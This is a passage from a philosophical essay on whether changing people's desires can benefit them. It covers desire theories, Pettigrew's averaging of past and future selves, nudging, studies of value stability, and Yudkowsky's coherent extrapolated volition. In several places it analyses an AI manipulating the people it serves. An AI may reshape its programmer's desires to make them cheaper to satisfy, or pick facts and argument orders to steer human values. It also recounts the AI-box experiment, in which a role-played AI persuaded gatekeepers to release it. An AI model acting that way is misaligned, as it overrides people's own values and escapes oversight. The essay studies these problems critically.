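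Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, but he too would refuse it, and he thinks refusing isn't irrational. These views are consistent, because a theory of what is good for you doesn't imply that you must always choose it. But they don't explain the refusal.

Another response is to discount artificially aroused desires. Heathwood describes a late-night television advertisement that makes someone desperate to own a Flowbee, a vacuum cleaner attachment that cuts hair. The desire often disappears when the gadget arrives, in which case the theory already implies that owning it does the buyer no good. Or the buyer may have spent money they needed for other things. But if the buyer can afford it and is still happy with it, Heathwood thinks it has made them better off and that denying this would be paternalistic. Critics might say the buyer doesn't "really" want it. Heathwood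 answers that this can only mean the desire conflicts with many of the buyer's other desires.

That is convincing about the Flowbee. But Arneson's pill removes the desires that would have conflicted with the new ones, so the new desires are perfectly authentic by this test. The test therefore gives us less reason to object to a pill that removes more of the conflicting desires.

Ignoring artificial desires altogether has its own problems. As Dietz notes, the hypnotised woman would then gain nothing from her book, however much she wanted it. It would also still be good to give people as many easy desires as possible, provided one used an approved method. (Which methods leave a person's new values with any authority is a further question.)

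A milder proposal gives new desires less weight. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues that how much you gain from satisfying a desire should depend on its average strength and on how long you have had it. The proposal deals with fleeting desires, such as the urge to shout at another driver. The simplest version multiplies strength by time. If the cello player has wanted to play for 20 years, satisfying that desire is worth 6 × 20 = 120, while satisfying a desire for jigsaws that she has had for one year is worth 10 × 1 = 10. But this discount mostly postpones the problem, because after 12 years the jigsaws are worth 120 too. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that each extra year should add less than the one before, which would prevent old but weak desires from dominating but would also let a strong implanted desire catch up sooner.

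Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, argues that the theory needs no changes, because people's descriptions of these cases leave out some of the desires involved. In Dale Dorsey's example, Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and only has to pass the last set of tests. She could instead take a pill that would replace this ambition with an equally strong desire to be what she already is. The theory seems to imply that it makes no difference which she does. But Yu thinks that a realistic Faith would also want to keep the desires that are central to her identity, to avoid changing her mind by artificial means, and to live a meaningful life. If her ambition has a strength of 5 and she has one hidden desire with a strength of 3, the scores are

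becoming an astronaut: 5 + 3 = 8
taking the pill: 5 − 3 = 2

The pill might also produce a "counter-desire", such as a desire to be rid of her old ambition. If the counter-desire has a strength of 3, taking the pill scores 5 − 3 + 3 = 5, which is still less than the 8 for refusing. If it has a strength of 6, the two options tie, and Yu accepts that Faith's own interests would then give her no reason to prefer either. Yu thinks this is a minor drawback, since Faith might still have other reasons to refuse, such as self-respect.

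Hidden desires probably explain some of our reluctance, but Faith's case is easy to explain this way because the ambition and its replacement are equally strong. If the cello player has a hidden desire with a strength of 3, keeping the cello scores 6 + 3 = 9 and taking the pill scores 10 − 3 = 7, so she should refuse. If the pill also gives her a counter-desire with a strength of 3, as its designer would presumably ensure, taking it scores 10 and she should take it.

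*The Desire Machine* proposes a larger change, weighting each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how much its object is worth wanting. If the cello had a weight of 1 and jigsaws a weight of 0.5, the cello player would go from 6 to 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the pill would be bad for her. Desires for injustice or permanent idleness would get very low weights, so the machine would be bad for people too. What is worth wanting can vary between individuals, as dog food is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner. This is the only one of these proposals that clearly rules out the desire machine, but it gives up the idea that a person's good depends only on what they want, and it requires someone to judge how much the object of each desire is worth wanting.

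### When each life changes the preferences

Instead of adding up desires, we could ask which life the person prefers, but the answer may depend on which life they lead. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes a philosopher who must choose between teaching in Oxford and playing the folk fiddle in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life they choose. Each life is better than the other by the preferences the philosopher would have in it. In another example, someone knows that if they marry they will become a perfectionist about marriage and wish they were single, and that if they stay single they will wish they were married. Each life is then worse than the other by the preferences they would have in it.

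The problem also arises outside desire theories. Some theorists think a good life must be both objectively worthwhile and endorsed by the person living it, and they may let preferences break ties between equally worthwhile lives. If teaching and fiddling are equally worthwhile, the philosopher's preferences will break the tie in favour of teaching in one life and fiddling in the other.

It seems safer to rely on preferences only when they are the same in both lives. Under this principle, which Bykvist calls Dominance, life A is better for you than life B if you would prefer A whichever of them you led. A second plausible principle is that a life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while leading it. Bykvist shows that these principles can contradict each other. In the table, positive numbers mean that the person favours a life, negative numbers that they dislike it, and zero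 that they are neutral.

| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If they lead life A | 0 | −2 |
| If they lead life B | 8 | 6 |

If a person leads life A, they feel neutral about it (0) and disfavour B (−2), so A isn't good for them. If they lead life B, they favour it (6), though they favour A more (8), so B is good for them. A life that isn't good for someone can't be better for them than one that is, so A is not better than B. But they prefer A to B whichever life they lead, so according to Dominance, A is better than B.

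We could keep Dominance and give up the second principle, but Dominance causes trouble even alone. Suppose there are three possible lives, and the person would rank them as follows:

In life A: C ≻ A ≻ B
In life B: A ≻ B ≻ C
In life C: B ≻ C ≻ A

The person prefers life A to life B in both of those lives, so A is better than B. In the same way, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The person's ranking in each life is coherent, but the comparisons form a cycle, so no life is best.

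More information might remove some of these conflicts. A single person who learned that they would not want to be married after the wedding might stop wanting to marry. But Bykvist points out that this works only for desires that are conditional on their own persistence. You can want to be honest in the future even if you will no longer care about honesty by then. The juice pill and the cruelty pill differ in this way too. Most people want milkshakes only for as long as they enjoy them, but want to avoid hurting dogs whatever they later come to feel.

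Bykvist concludes that we should give up Dominance and read the table diagonally, comparing how the person would feel about A while leading A (0) with how they would feel about B while leading B (6). On this view, B is better, and how the person would feel about a life they weren't leading is irrelevant. The method requires us to compare the strength of attitudes between different possible selves, but we make similar comparisons whenever we say that one person loves their partner more than another does.

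The diagonal view avoids the contradiction, but it gives no reason to refuse a pill. If the cello player's numbers stand for her attitudes to her life as a whole, the life with jigsaws scores higher, 10 to 6. Bykvist's model leaves room for refusing, because it counts only rational and autonomous desires, and Bykvist says the paper doesn't deal with creating new desires in order to satisfy them. The model also assumes that people's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, discusses attitudes that change within a life, and Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues against the diagonal approach to them. Richard Pettigrew has proposed another option, giving some weight to each of a person's past, present and future selves.

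### A changed good under an unchanged standard

If a person's good depends on their desires, a pill can change what is good for them without changing the standard of rightness, as in the juice case. Secretly giving the drinker the pill may have been wrong, but a friend should still pour them the juice afterwards.

The dog-kicker's good may have changed in the same way. Heathwood accepts that a terrorist who loves to see children suffer may be well off, and thinks this is partly why the situation outrages us. If kicking dogs now benefits the dog-kicker, his benefit is only one thing to weigh against the dogs' pain.

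But an unchanging standard may not protect the desires people already have. Preference utilitarians hold that we should maximise the overall satisfaction of preferences, and they can apply this standard whatever people come to want. Zinke observes in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts or by changing the preference, and argues that the second sometimes seems morally right. Yu's example of a man who badly wants to be taller supports this, because he would be much better off if he could want to be the height he is. Even a defender of the reactive view could welcome the end of his frustration, and would deny only that his new contentment was a further benefit.

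An agent with a fixed instruction to benefit someone, and a proactive theory of what benefits them, would therefore have much the same reason to change that person's desires as the AI that made its programmer want iron. To avoid this, the standard would have to count only desires that the agent did not create, or include a separate objection to changing people against their will. St. Jules finds such an objection puzzling if the change would be better for the person, because it is then unclear whom the rule is for. One answer is that people care about more than their own welfare, and a rule can protect their right to decide what becomes of them. It could allow the cello player to take the pill if she chose to, but forbid others from slipping it into her tea. If someone did so anyway and nobody could reverse the effects, her friends should help her satisfy her new desires, for example by buying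 her jigsaws.

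## Whether stable values lie beneath changing desires

The pill seems to have replaced something important to the cello player. But perhaps she always wanted an absorbing way to spend her evenings, and the pill only changed what absorbs her. If people have a stable value system beneath their changing desires, an agent could serve that system without having to choose between the earlier person and the later one.

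Temptation often fits this picture. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) describes someone who, at 1 p.m., most wants to spend five minutes on social media, would next prefer not to log on, and least wants to spend half an hour there. Five minutes after logging on, they want the half-hour most. By 1:31 they have logged off, and their original ranking has returned. The natural explanation is that their values stayed the same while being logged on temporarily distorted their desires.

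Other changes last, such as those that follow from becoming a parent or moving to another country. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) considers three ways something might stay fixed through such changes, and rejects all three as general solutions.

### The same value, differently supplied

Suppose a friend offers on Monday to bring you ice cream on Friday. Early in the week you prefer lemon sorbet, but by Friday you always prefer dark chocolate. You should ask for the chocolate, and this can be right without any change in your values. All week you want the pleasure of eating ice cream, and only the flavour that provides it changes. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain addiction and the effects of advertising in a similar way, without supposing that people's tastes change.

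The method is to describe the outcomes more finely. Once each outcome has a day attached, one unchanging utility function can include both of these rankings:

lemon on Monday ≻ chocolate on Monday
chocolate on Friday ≻ lemon on Friday

Pettigrew accepts this account of the ice cream. It also works for the juice case, if the drinker wanted a pleasant drink all along.

Appealing to a stable underlying value works less well for Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her well enough, and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on the values of their workplace, and if she joins the police and comes to value conformity more, police work will suit her very slightly better than conservation would suit her now. The ice cream eater values pleasure throughout,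 but it is hard to say what Aneri values throughout. The best candidate seems to be getting whatever she prefers at the time.

We could then score a life by adding up how far each moment gives Aneri what she wants at that moment. On this method she has to join the police, because that life scores slightly higher. Pettigrew objects that the method gives her current values no weight against a slightly better fit with different ones. Someone who would drop any value for that reason hardly holds it. Yudkowsky's AI rated futures similarly, by whether the people in them had what they wanted at the time.

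The method also has trouble with long projects. Chinara wants very much to have written a novel, though she doesn't much like writing, and she expects to stop caring about the novel once it is finished. So she will never get what she wants at the time she wants it, and the method advises her not to start. Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write it, since every day she would be working towards something she valued. One could instead add up how much she values her whole life at each moment, but Pettigrew points out that this is a version of the averaging method described below.

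A general enough description can make any value look permanent. If a pill makes a man approve of kicking dogs, someone could say that he has always valued doing what he approves of, and that the pill changed only what he approves of. This may be true, but it gives his friends no grounds for objecting to the kicking.

### Values about which values to have

People also have preferences about their own preferences. López de Sa, for example, wanted to be rid of his desire to smoke. When people's preferences are about to change, they could ask which set they would rather have. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something similar for major life decisions.

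Pettigrew's example of a case it handles well is Giang, who values seriousness in everything and frivolity not at all. He would like to be a little less like this, and his friend Gail seems to have the balance right. If he spends more time with her, his preferences will gradually come to match hers. Judged by his present preferences, he would be wasting time on jokes, but he wants different preferences, so he has a reason to see more of Gail.

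But higher-order preferences often change along with the preferences they are about. A person who prefers to remain child-free may also be glad to have that preference. After adopting a child, they may prefer being a parent and be just as glad to have that preference instead. If asked which preferences they would rather have, they would give one answer before the adoption and another after it. They could appeal to a third level of preferences, but those might change too, and few people have preferences above that level.

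Pettigrew also doubts that higher-order preferences should take priority when they conflict with lower-order ones. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C has to give up one of these opinions, but logic doesn't determine which. Similarly, a person who prefers the television show *The X Factor* to Handel and wishes they didn't could learn to like Handel, or could decide that they were being a snob. Higher-order preferences deserve more trust if they come from more careful thought, but then their authority comes from the careful thought, which can also go into lower-order preferences.

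### Beliefs about what is really valuable

The third possibility is that people's desires track their opinions about what is objectively valuable. When their desires change, they have revised an estimate, and the thing they are estimating has stayed the same. Pettigrew attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood. How much a person values an outcome is then

U(outcome) = Σ P(V is the true value function) × V(outcome),

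where the sum runs over every value function V that they think might be the true one.

Effie, who is 20, is deciding whether to join the army. She considers two possibilities equally likely. On one, a soldier's life is worth 9, and on the other it is worth 1. A civilian life is worth 5 on both. She therefore values a soldier's life at

(0.5 × 9) + (0.5 × 1) = 5,

and is indifferent. If by the age of 30 she has become 90% confident in the first possibility, she will value a soldier's life at (0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × 1) = 8.2. Her enthusiasm has grown, but the true value function has not changed.

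The idea that stable values lie beneath changing desires fits how people often talk, as when new parents say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. It would also make preference change a much easier problem. An agent could treat someone's later opinions as evidence about what is valuable, giving them more weight if they came from experience and none if they came from a pill.

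Pettigrew objects that the view requires far too many objective facts. Most people agree that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But for the formula to work, there must also be a fact about whether self-direction is better than conformity, whether particle physics is a better pursuit than playing in a band, and by exactly how much. This is a good objection to the view as a complete theory, but it leaves room for a partial one, on which some questions have objective answers and many don't. Whether cruelty to dogs is wrong could easily have an objective answer even if the choice between cellos and jigsaws doesn't.

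### Averaging the values of different selves

Where nothing stable settles the matter, Pettigrew suggests treating a person as a group of selves at different times, whose values may conflict. The current self makes decisions for the whole group and should take the other selves' values into account. The value to use for each outcome is a weighted average:

U(outcome) = α₁U₁(outcome) + α₂U₂(outcome) + … + αₙUₙ(outcome),

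where U₁ to Uₙ are the utility functions of the person's past, present and future selves in that outcome, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1.

The rule averages a person's utilities at different times, but not their beliefs. Beliefs at different times all aim at the truth, so the current self can use its own beliefs and treat what it knows about the others as evidence. Pettigrew thinks utilities have no such common aim, so a self could fairly complain if the decision ignored what it valued.

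Pettigrew works through an example in *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023). Someone without children is deciding whether to adopt. They currently prefer to stay child-free, but expect to become devoted to any child they adopt. These are the utilities:

| | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
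| After not adopting | 12 | 8 |

Suppose they give their current self three times the weight of their future self, perhaps because they don't recognise themselves in the devoted parent. The value of adopting is then

(¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38.

If they stay child-free, their values don't change, so that outcome is worth 12 whatever the weights. They should adopt, although they don't currently want to. The parent's low opinion of the child-free life (the 4 in the table) doesn't count, because nobody holds it if they stay child-free.

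The result depends on the weight that the person gives to the future parent:

| Weight on the future parent | Value of adopting | Value of staying child-free |
|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 11 | 12 |
| 1/30 | 12 | 12 |
| 1/4 | 38 | 12 |
| 1/2 | 68 | 12 |

Adopting has the higher value here unless the future self gets almost no weight, because the parent's devotion is so strong. If the parent would value the new life at only 20, adopting would be worth 11 with a weight of 1/4 on the future self and 14 with a weight of 1/2. Two people who agreed about everything else could then reach opposite decisions because they weighted their future selves differently.

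The average also gives an answer when someone would prefer being a parent whichever life they led, the pattern that caused trouble for Bykvist's Dominance principle. Suppose that before deciding, this person values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. After adopting, they would value parenthood at 12 and a child-free life at 8. With the same weights as before, adopting is worth (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99, less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the person should stay child-free, with slight regret.

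### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew thinks people normally have a duty to give each of their other selves at least some weight, and may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices they benefit from. But they don't have to give any weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. Someone about to take the cruelty pill can therefore ignore their future enthusiasm for kicking dogs. After the pill, if they came to find their old scruples abhorrent, they could ignore those too. Beyond these duties, people are largely free to decide how much weight each self gets, and many give less to selves they identify with less.

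In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) argues that this freedom limits the theory's practical use. Burri discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension payments to charity once he retires. Fernando likes the idea and could bind himself to it now, but he knows that by then he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The averaging rule recommends the donation or the portraits depending on the weights, and rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1.

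Pettigrew suggests that Fernando has reason to favour his current self because he is psychologically closer to it, sharing more of its memories and values, for example. Burri replies with Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits, but Burri thinks it would be at least as reasonable for her to give more weight to her later self, whose values are morally better. The theory can accommodate this by letting the moral quality of a self's values affect its weight. But then the moral judgment determines the result of the averaging. Burri still recommends the book, doubting that any work in decision theory could offer much more guidance.

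Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that the rule treats a person as a group, which ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person and not just a series of moments of consciousness. Parents, for example, don't usually see their child-free past selves as strangers to negotiate with. The rule's averages also depend on comparing how strongly different selves feel, as Bykvist's diagonal method did. Pettigrew concedes that describing the same outcomes in more or less detail can change the rule's recommendations, though he argues that one level of detail is right.

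### When someone else produces the future self

The future parent's preferences count because the person might become that parent. It is less clear that they should count as much if someone else arranged for the person to become that parent.

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any, for example by putting healthy food at the top of a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a government's use of a nudge is legitimate if the people it influenced would judge themselves better off for it afterwards, given full information and time to think. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that this test can fail when the nudge changes people's values. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child. The person comes to love the child so much that they are glad when they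 learn what the government did.

A nudge passes Pettigrew's revised test if the person's weighted average would favour it both before and after the nudge. The nudge fails in the case of the regretful parent, where adopting is worth 99 and staying child-free 120. But a nudge towards adopting passes in the first case, where adopting is worth 38 and staying child-free 12.

That may be acceptable if the devotion would develop in the ordinary way, but the agent doing the nudging might also be able to control how devoted the parent becomes. With the same weights, adopting is worth more than 12 whenever the future parent values it at more than 24, because (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 24) = 12. As long as the future self has some weight, an agent that could instil enough devotion could always pass the test.

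The same thing happens with Yudkowsky's programmer, who weakly wants 20 units of X and has no use for iron. If the programmer's future self gets a quarter of the weight, giving the programmer 30 units of iron and a strong desire for them is worth ¼ × 60 = 15, less than the 20 from making X, so the AI should make X. But 41 units are worth ¼ × 82 = 20.5, which is more than 20. With averaging, the AI has to produce more iron before it gains by changing the programmer's desires, but it still has an incentive to change them.

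Pettigrew has a further objection to some nudges of this kind. If the person hasn't decided how much weight to give their future self, and would have chosen weights that favour staying child-free, Pettigrew thinks the government should not nudge them into adopting. The reason is that governments, and perhaps any actor with great power over people's lives, should not shape what those people want. Pettigrew does not claim that people must form their values entirely by themselves, since nobody does. Pettigrew would allow the nudge given strong evidence that the person would have chosen weights that favour adopting.

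This is a good reason, but it seems to apply more widely than Pettigrew allows. A government that nudges someone into parenthood is shaping what that person wants, whether or not the person has already chosen their weights. Under a safer rule, the agent would give no weight to the preferences of a future self it had produced, unless the person had asked for the change. But the agent would again have to tell which changes it had caused.

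### Learning and genuine change

An agent might avoid some of these problems by separating two kinds of change. In one, people find out more about what they already valued. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe models in which a person has settled preferences but doesn't yet know all of them, as when someone has to try several kinds of food to find out which they like. An AI assistant can then aim to satisfy the preferences the person will discover. Similarly, when people have false beliefs, it can serve what they would want if they were better informed, or even if they thought harder.

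Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast this with genuine value change, in which a person's informed preferences themselves change. A person's values may drift over the years, someone may take up an art to learn to appreciate it, or people can adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment. In these cases the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones, so an assistant can't justify following them as a better guide to what the person wanted all along.

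Some cases are easy to classify. The lottery player who discovers the winning number has learned something, while the cruelty pill changes what a person wants without teaching them anything. The new parent is harder to classify. Holding the baby may have taught them how important family is, or it may have made family important to them, which would be a genuine change. The parent may be unable to tell which happened, because both would feel like a discovery.

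The parent might have felt the same way earlier if they had known what holding their baby was like. But they might not be able to know this without holding the baby, and that experience may be what changes their values. Whether they would have felt the same way also depends on what counts as information and what counts as influence, a problem for any attempt to work out what someone would value after reflection.

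So the distinction gives an agent a reason to follow some changes, but it doesn't settle how the agent should treat the rest. An agent that refused to follow any genuine change would ignore people who had deliberately learned to love an art.

### Moral judgments over two weeks

How often people's values genuinely change is partly an empirical question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The study described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, years of life they would gain, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

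Participants completed up to five sessions over as much as two weeks, making 60 comparisons in each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not remember them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks.

On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their own more common answer roughly 35% of the time. Answers were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured one patient, and less steady when the features were evenly split. People also changed their answers more often when they took more features into account.

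This measure shows how reliably people apply their values to particular cases, but it can't show that the values changed. Some of the repeats came within a single session, and a person who changes their answer that quickly has probably not acquired new moral standards. A person with fixed values could also waver between two patients who are almost equally deserving by those values.

Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to each session to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each feature. They then compared the predictions of each person's models from different sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

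The second measure comes closer to a person's standards because it covers the whole pattern of their choices. It is still rough, because 60 noisy answers will produce somewhat different models even if the person's standards haven't changed. That noise alone would not make agreement fall as the gap grew, so something other than chance was probably changing. But the correlation is weak, and it could come from growing boredom as easily as from a change of values.

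Dividing the participants at the median on each measure produced four groups:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

These numbers show that the two kinds of instability tend to go together. Because the division is at the median, they don't measure the absolute share of people with unstable values. People in the top row came to rely on fewer features over time. Those in the bottom right group kept using many features but changed how much importance they gave to each.

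Instability also made people harder to predict. For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher in the bottom right group than in the top left. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, models trained on one session got worse at predicting people in the bottom right group as time passed.

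Keswani and colleagues suggest that people who came to use fewer features may have been tired, in which case an AI should probably follow their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. They note that their participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and that values may change more over periods longer than two weeks.

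### Values over years

Psychologists who study basic values usually ask people how important abstract ideals are to them. Shalom Schwartz sorted these ideals into four broad groups. Conservation covers tradition, conformity and security. Openness to change includes self-direction, which Aneri weighed against conformity. Self-transcendence is concern for others, and self-enhancement is concern for one's own success and power.

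Researchers have generally assumed that people's priorities among these values form by early adulthood and then stay fairly stable, but *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, a 2023 study of two German panels, calls the evidence for this scarce and largely inconclusive. Most earlier studies were short, and many compared people of different ages at a single time. In such comparisons, older people tend to value conservation more and self-enhancement less. That could mean that values change with age, or that people born in the 1940s have always had different values from people born in the 1990s.

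Following the same people for many years helps to separate these explanations. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, a 2024 study using 11 years of data, found only two earlier long-term projects of this kind on adults. One followed Germans for 18 years in one sample and 26 years in another, and the other followed Dutch adults for 12 years. The German research found changes in adults' value priorities. The 12-year Dutch study, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, notes that calling values "relatively stable" leaves room for change after childhood. It lists the causes Schwartz proposed, including wars and economic crises, physical decline, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement.

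These studies can show whether people's stated priorities last, which a two-week experiment cannot. But an average can stay the same even when many people's priorities change, for example if half of a panel comes to care more about tradition and the other half less. Even a person whose answers never change may not have kept the same standards, because the questions are so abstract. Someone who took the cruelty pill might rate kindness as highly as ever but no longer think they should be kind to dogs.

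Changed answers are ambiguous too. A retired person who gives less importance to success may have come to see ambition as hollow, or may just have less use for it now, as the ice cream eater has less use for lemon sorbet on a Friday. Asking about particular cases, as the kidney study did, would be better at detecting a change like the dog-kicker's. To learn how stable people's standards are, researchers would have to put the same cases to the same people over decades and ask for their reasons each time.

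## Which changes of value should count

Even if researchers asked the same people about the same cases for decades, someone would still have to decide which of those people's new values to respect. Toby Ord raised this problem in the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*. Yudkowsky had said that "right" refers to a fixed question. Ord asked where a particular person's question comes from, and what happens if the person's preferences change. The person might mean something different by "should" afterwards, or might be mistaken either before the change or after it.

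### Mary's question

Yudkowsky answered that a person's starting question includes how they respond to arguments. Ord had written Q_P for the question person P is asking. Yudkowsky added EV_Q_P for what this question becomes when someone works out where P's responses would lead. This is a form of extrapolation, which means working out what a person would value after specified improvements, such as more knowledge or reflection.

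Ord tested the idea on an imaginary person called Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no other arguments would ever change her values. Ord asked which question was Mary's, and Yudkowsky's reply amounts to this:

Q_Mary = "What maximises Mary's pleasure?", plus her responsiveness to the arguments
EV_Q_Mary = "What maximises the sum of everyone's pleasure?"

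Yudkowsky thought that "should" ordinarily refers to the second question. So Mary should already be helping other people, although she hasn't heard the arguments and doesn't care about anyone else. This is close to Ord's summary about being fully informed, which Yudkowsky had rejected, but he counts only some ways of changing Mary. A change caused by something in her starting question or its extrapolation would be moral progress, but an AI that reprogrammed her brain against her wishes would have harmed her, and something other than "should" would then direct her actions.

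Ord also asked whether it would matter if Mary strongly opposed any change to her values. Yudkowsky replied that people can reject a drug that would change their values, because giving someone a drug is not an argument. But some religious fundamentalists never want anything to change their values. Yudkowsky held that it is always valid to respond to factual arguments, and admitted that this was itself a moral judgment. So anyone who extrapolates a fundamentalist's values this way relies partly on their own moral judgment.

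### When every step has approval

Ord then described a chain of changes. Write V₁, V₂ and V₃ for a person's values at three times, and suppose that

V₁ approves of V₂,
V₂ approves of V₃, but
V₁ does not approve of V₃.

Ord asked, "Did two good changes make a bad change?" Yudkowsky called it progress, and said the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an earlier example of this pattern. An American abolitionist in 1800 might have been glad to learn that slavery would end. But most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. Most people today think that the abolitionists were wrong about marriage and that the whole series of changes was an improvement.

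Other chains fit the pattern and end badly. Suppose a man thinks he is too soft on his dog and wants to be stricter. Once he is strict, he admires harshness, and once he is harsh, he comes to enjoy kicking the dog. At each stage he approves of the next, but at the start he would have been appalled by the last. If we only require people to approve of each step just before they take it, we have to accept both chains, but if we require them to approve of the whole change by their original values, we have to reject both. Yudkowsky's answer therefore has to depend on what moved people from one step to the next.

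### Which arguments, and in what order

Ord suggested using the values a person would hold after hearing all relevant arguments. Yudkowsky objected that the word "relevant" already depends on a distinction between influences we approve of and influences we don't. Without that distinction, anything that would change a person's mind might count, including flattery and threats.

Ord had also suggested using the most convincing arguments, but people can find an argument convincing for bad reasons. A reader mentioned Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement. Two people who had been adamant that they would keep the AI in its box let it out. Beforehand they would have seen this as a moral failure, but by the end they presumably thought they were doing the right thing.

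Restricting the influences to true facts doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI that knows a million facts can pick the twenty that will move someone's values in the direction it chooses. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that changed people's values only by telling them new facts. Yudkowsky agreed that he wouldn't trust some AIs to tell him true facts, but added that he would trust others to give him drugs.

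It can also choose the order. Yudkowsky thought that people's values are not very coherent to begin with, so hearing the same arguments in different orders might leave them with different values for good. Ord's Mary is immune to this, because Ord stipulated that nothing else would move her. But suppose a more realistic Mary could hear two arguments. Argument A is that other people's pleasure feels to them just as hers feels to her. Argument B is that appeals to sympathy are how people get exploited. If she hears A first, she starts to care about others and takes B as a useful warning about con artists. If she hears B first, she dismisses A as an attempt to exploit her. Writing A(V) for the values that someone with values V has after hearing A, we get

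B(A(V)) ≠ A(B(V)).

Ten arguments can come in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and nothing in Mary's starting values need single out one of them as correct.

Yudkowsky thought the order of valid arguments mattered much more for AI than for ordinary life. When one human tells another a true fact that affects their morality, it generally helps, and nobody worries about the order. But a superintelligent AI could search a huge number of sequences of arguments for the one that suited it. His main idea was to consider all the sequences together and see where their results agree, instead of looking for a single best one.

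A reader objected that this still leaves open which influences to include, and jokingly asked whether hitting someone with an iron rod is an argument and whether "lying dead and gradually decaying" would count as coherent. The reader's point was that agreement between the results is only as good as the influences that produce it. For example, the results would agree perfectly if every sequence ended with the cruelty pill.

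Finally, an extrapolation has to start from people's present values. Yudkowsky compared defining a person's ideal values as the ones their ideal self would choose to writing a computer program that calls a function before anyone has defined it. Such a program either never stops or could output anything. Many sets of values would also fit the definition, since a committed dog-kicker's ideal self, as the dog-kicker imagines it, might choose to kick dogs. Yudkowsky instead proposed asking what people would mean by "wisdom" if they knew more, and then what those wiser people would mean by it. The first step still has to rely on people's present judgment.

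### Coherent extrapolated volition

The 2004 essay was an earlier attempt to turn these ideas into a goal for a very powerful AI. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together". Under his proposal, the AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. He meant this only as a starting procedure, which those wishes could then rewrite or replace.

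In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. He would ask for box B if he knew more, so in one sense he wants box B. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, and makes up the excuse that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become a better person who doesn't hate anyone. Which of his desires count depends on this hope, so the AI would work out what Fred would want with less hatred in him, and would find that he would be horrified by his plan.

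This partly answers the objection to the word "relevant". The AI is supposed to extrapolate people in the way they would wish, so they determine which influences to approve of. But this helps only if they have such wishes. The man who admires harshness wishes he were harsher, so extrapolating his wish to improve might make him worse. Yudkowsky considered a version of this problem in which perhaps only 20% of people are nice or would become so, and the other 80% might vote to exclude them. He called this a real possibility, but thought programmers who adjusted the procedure to rule it out would be taking over the world.

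The essay introduces three measures to deal with uncertainty about the result. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. "Muddle" is how much those wishes contradict themselves, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree, at medium distance they would need a long education first, and at long distance they would not understand the wishes.

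If different paths lead to different values, the spread is large, and the AI should leave people's options open. It should also require much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it (though later in the essay Yudkowsky doubted that this rule belonged in the starting procedure). If the first order of evaluation produces no agreement, the programmers may try a second. If that fails too, they should conclude that humankind doesn't want anything in the required sense, rather than force an answer. This is a sensible way to handle order-dependence, but it leaves unanswered the questions on which order matters, which may include many of those people care about most.

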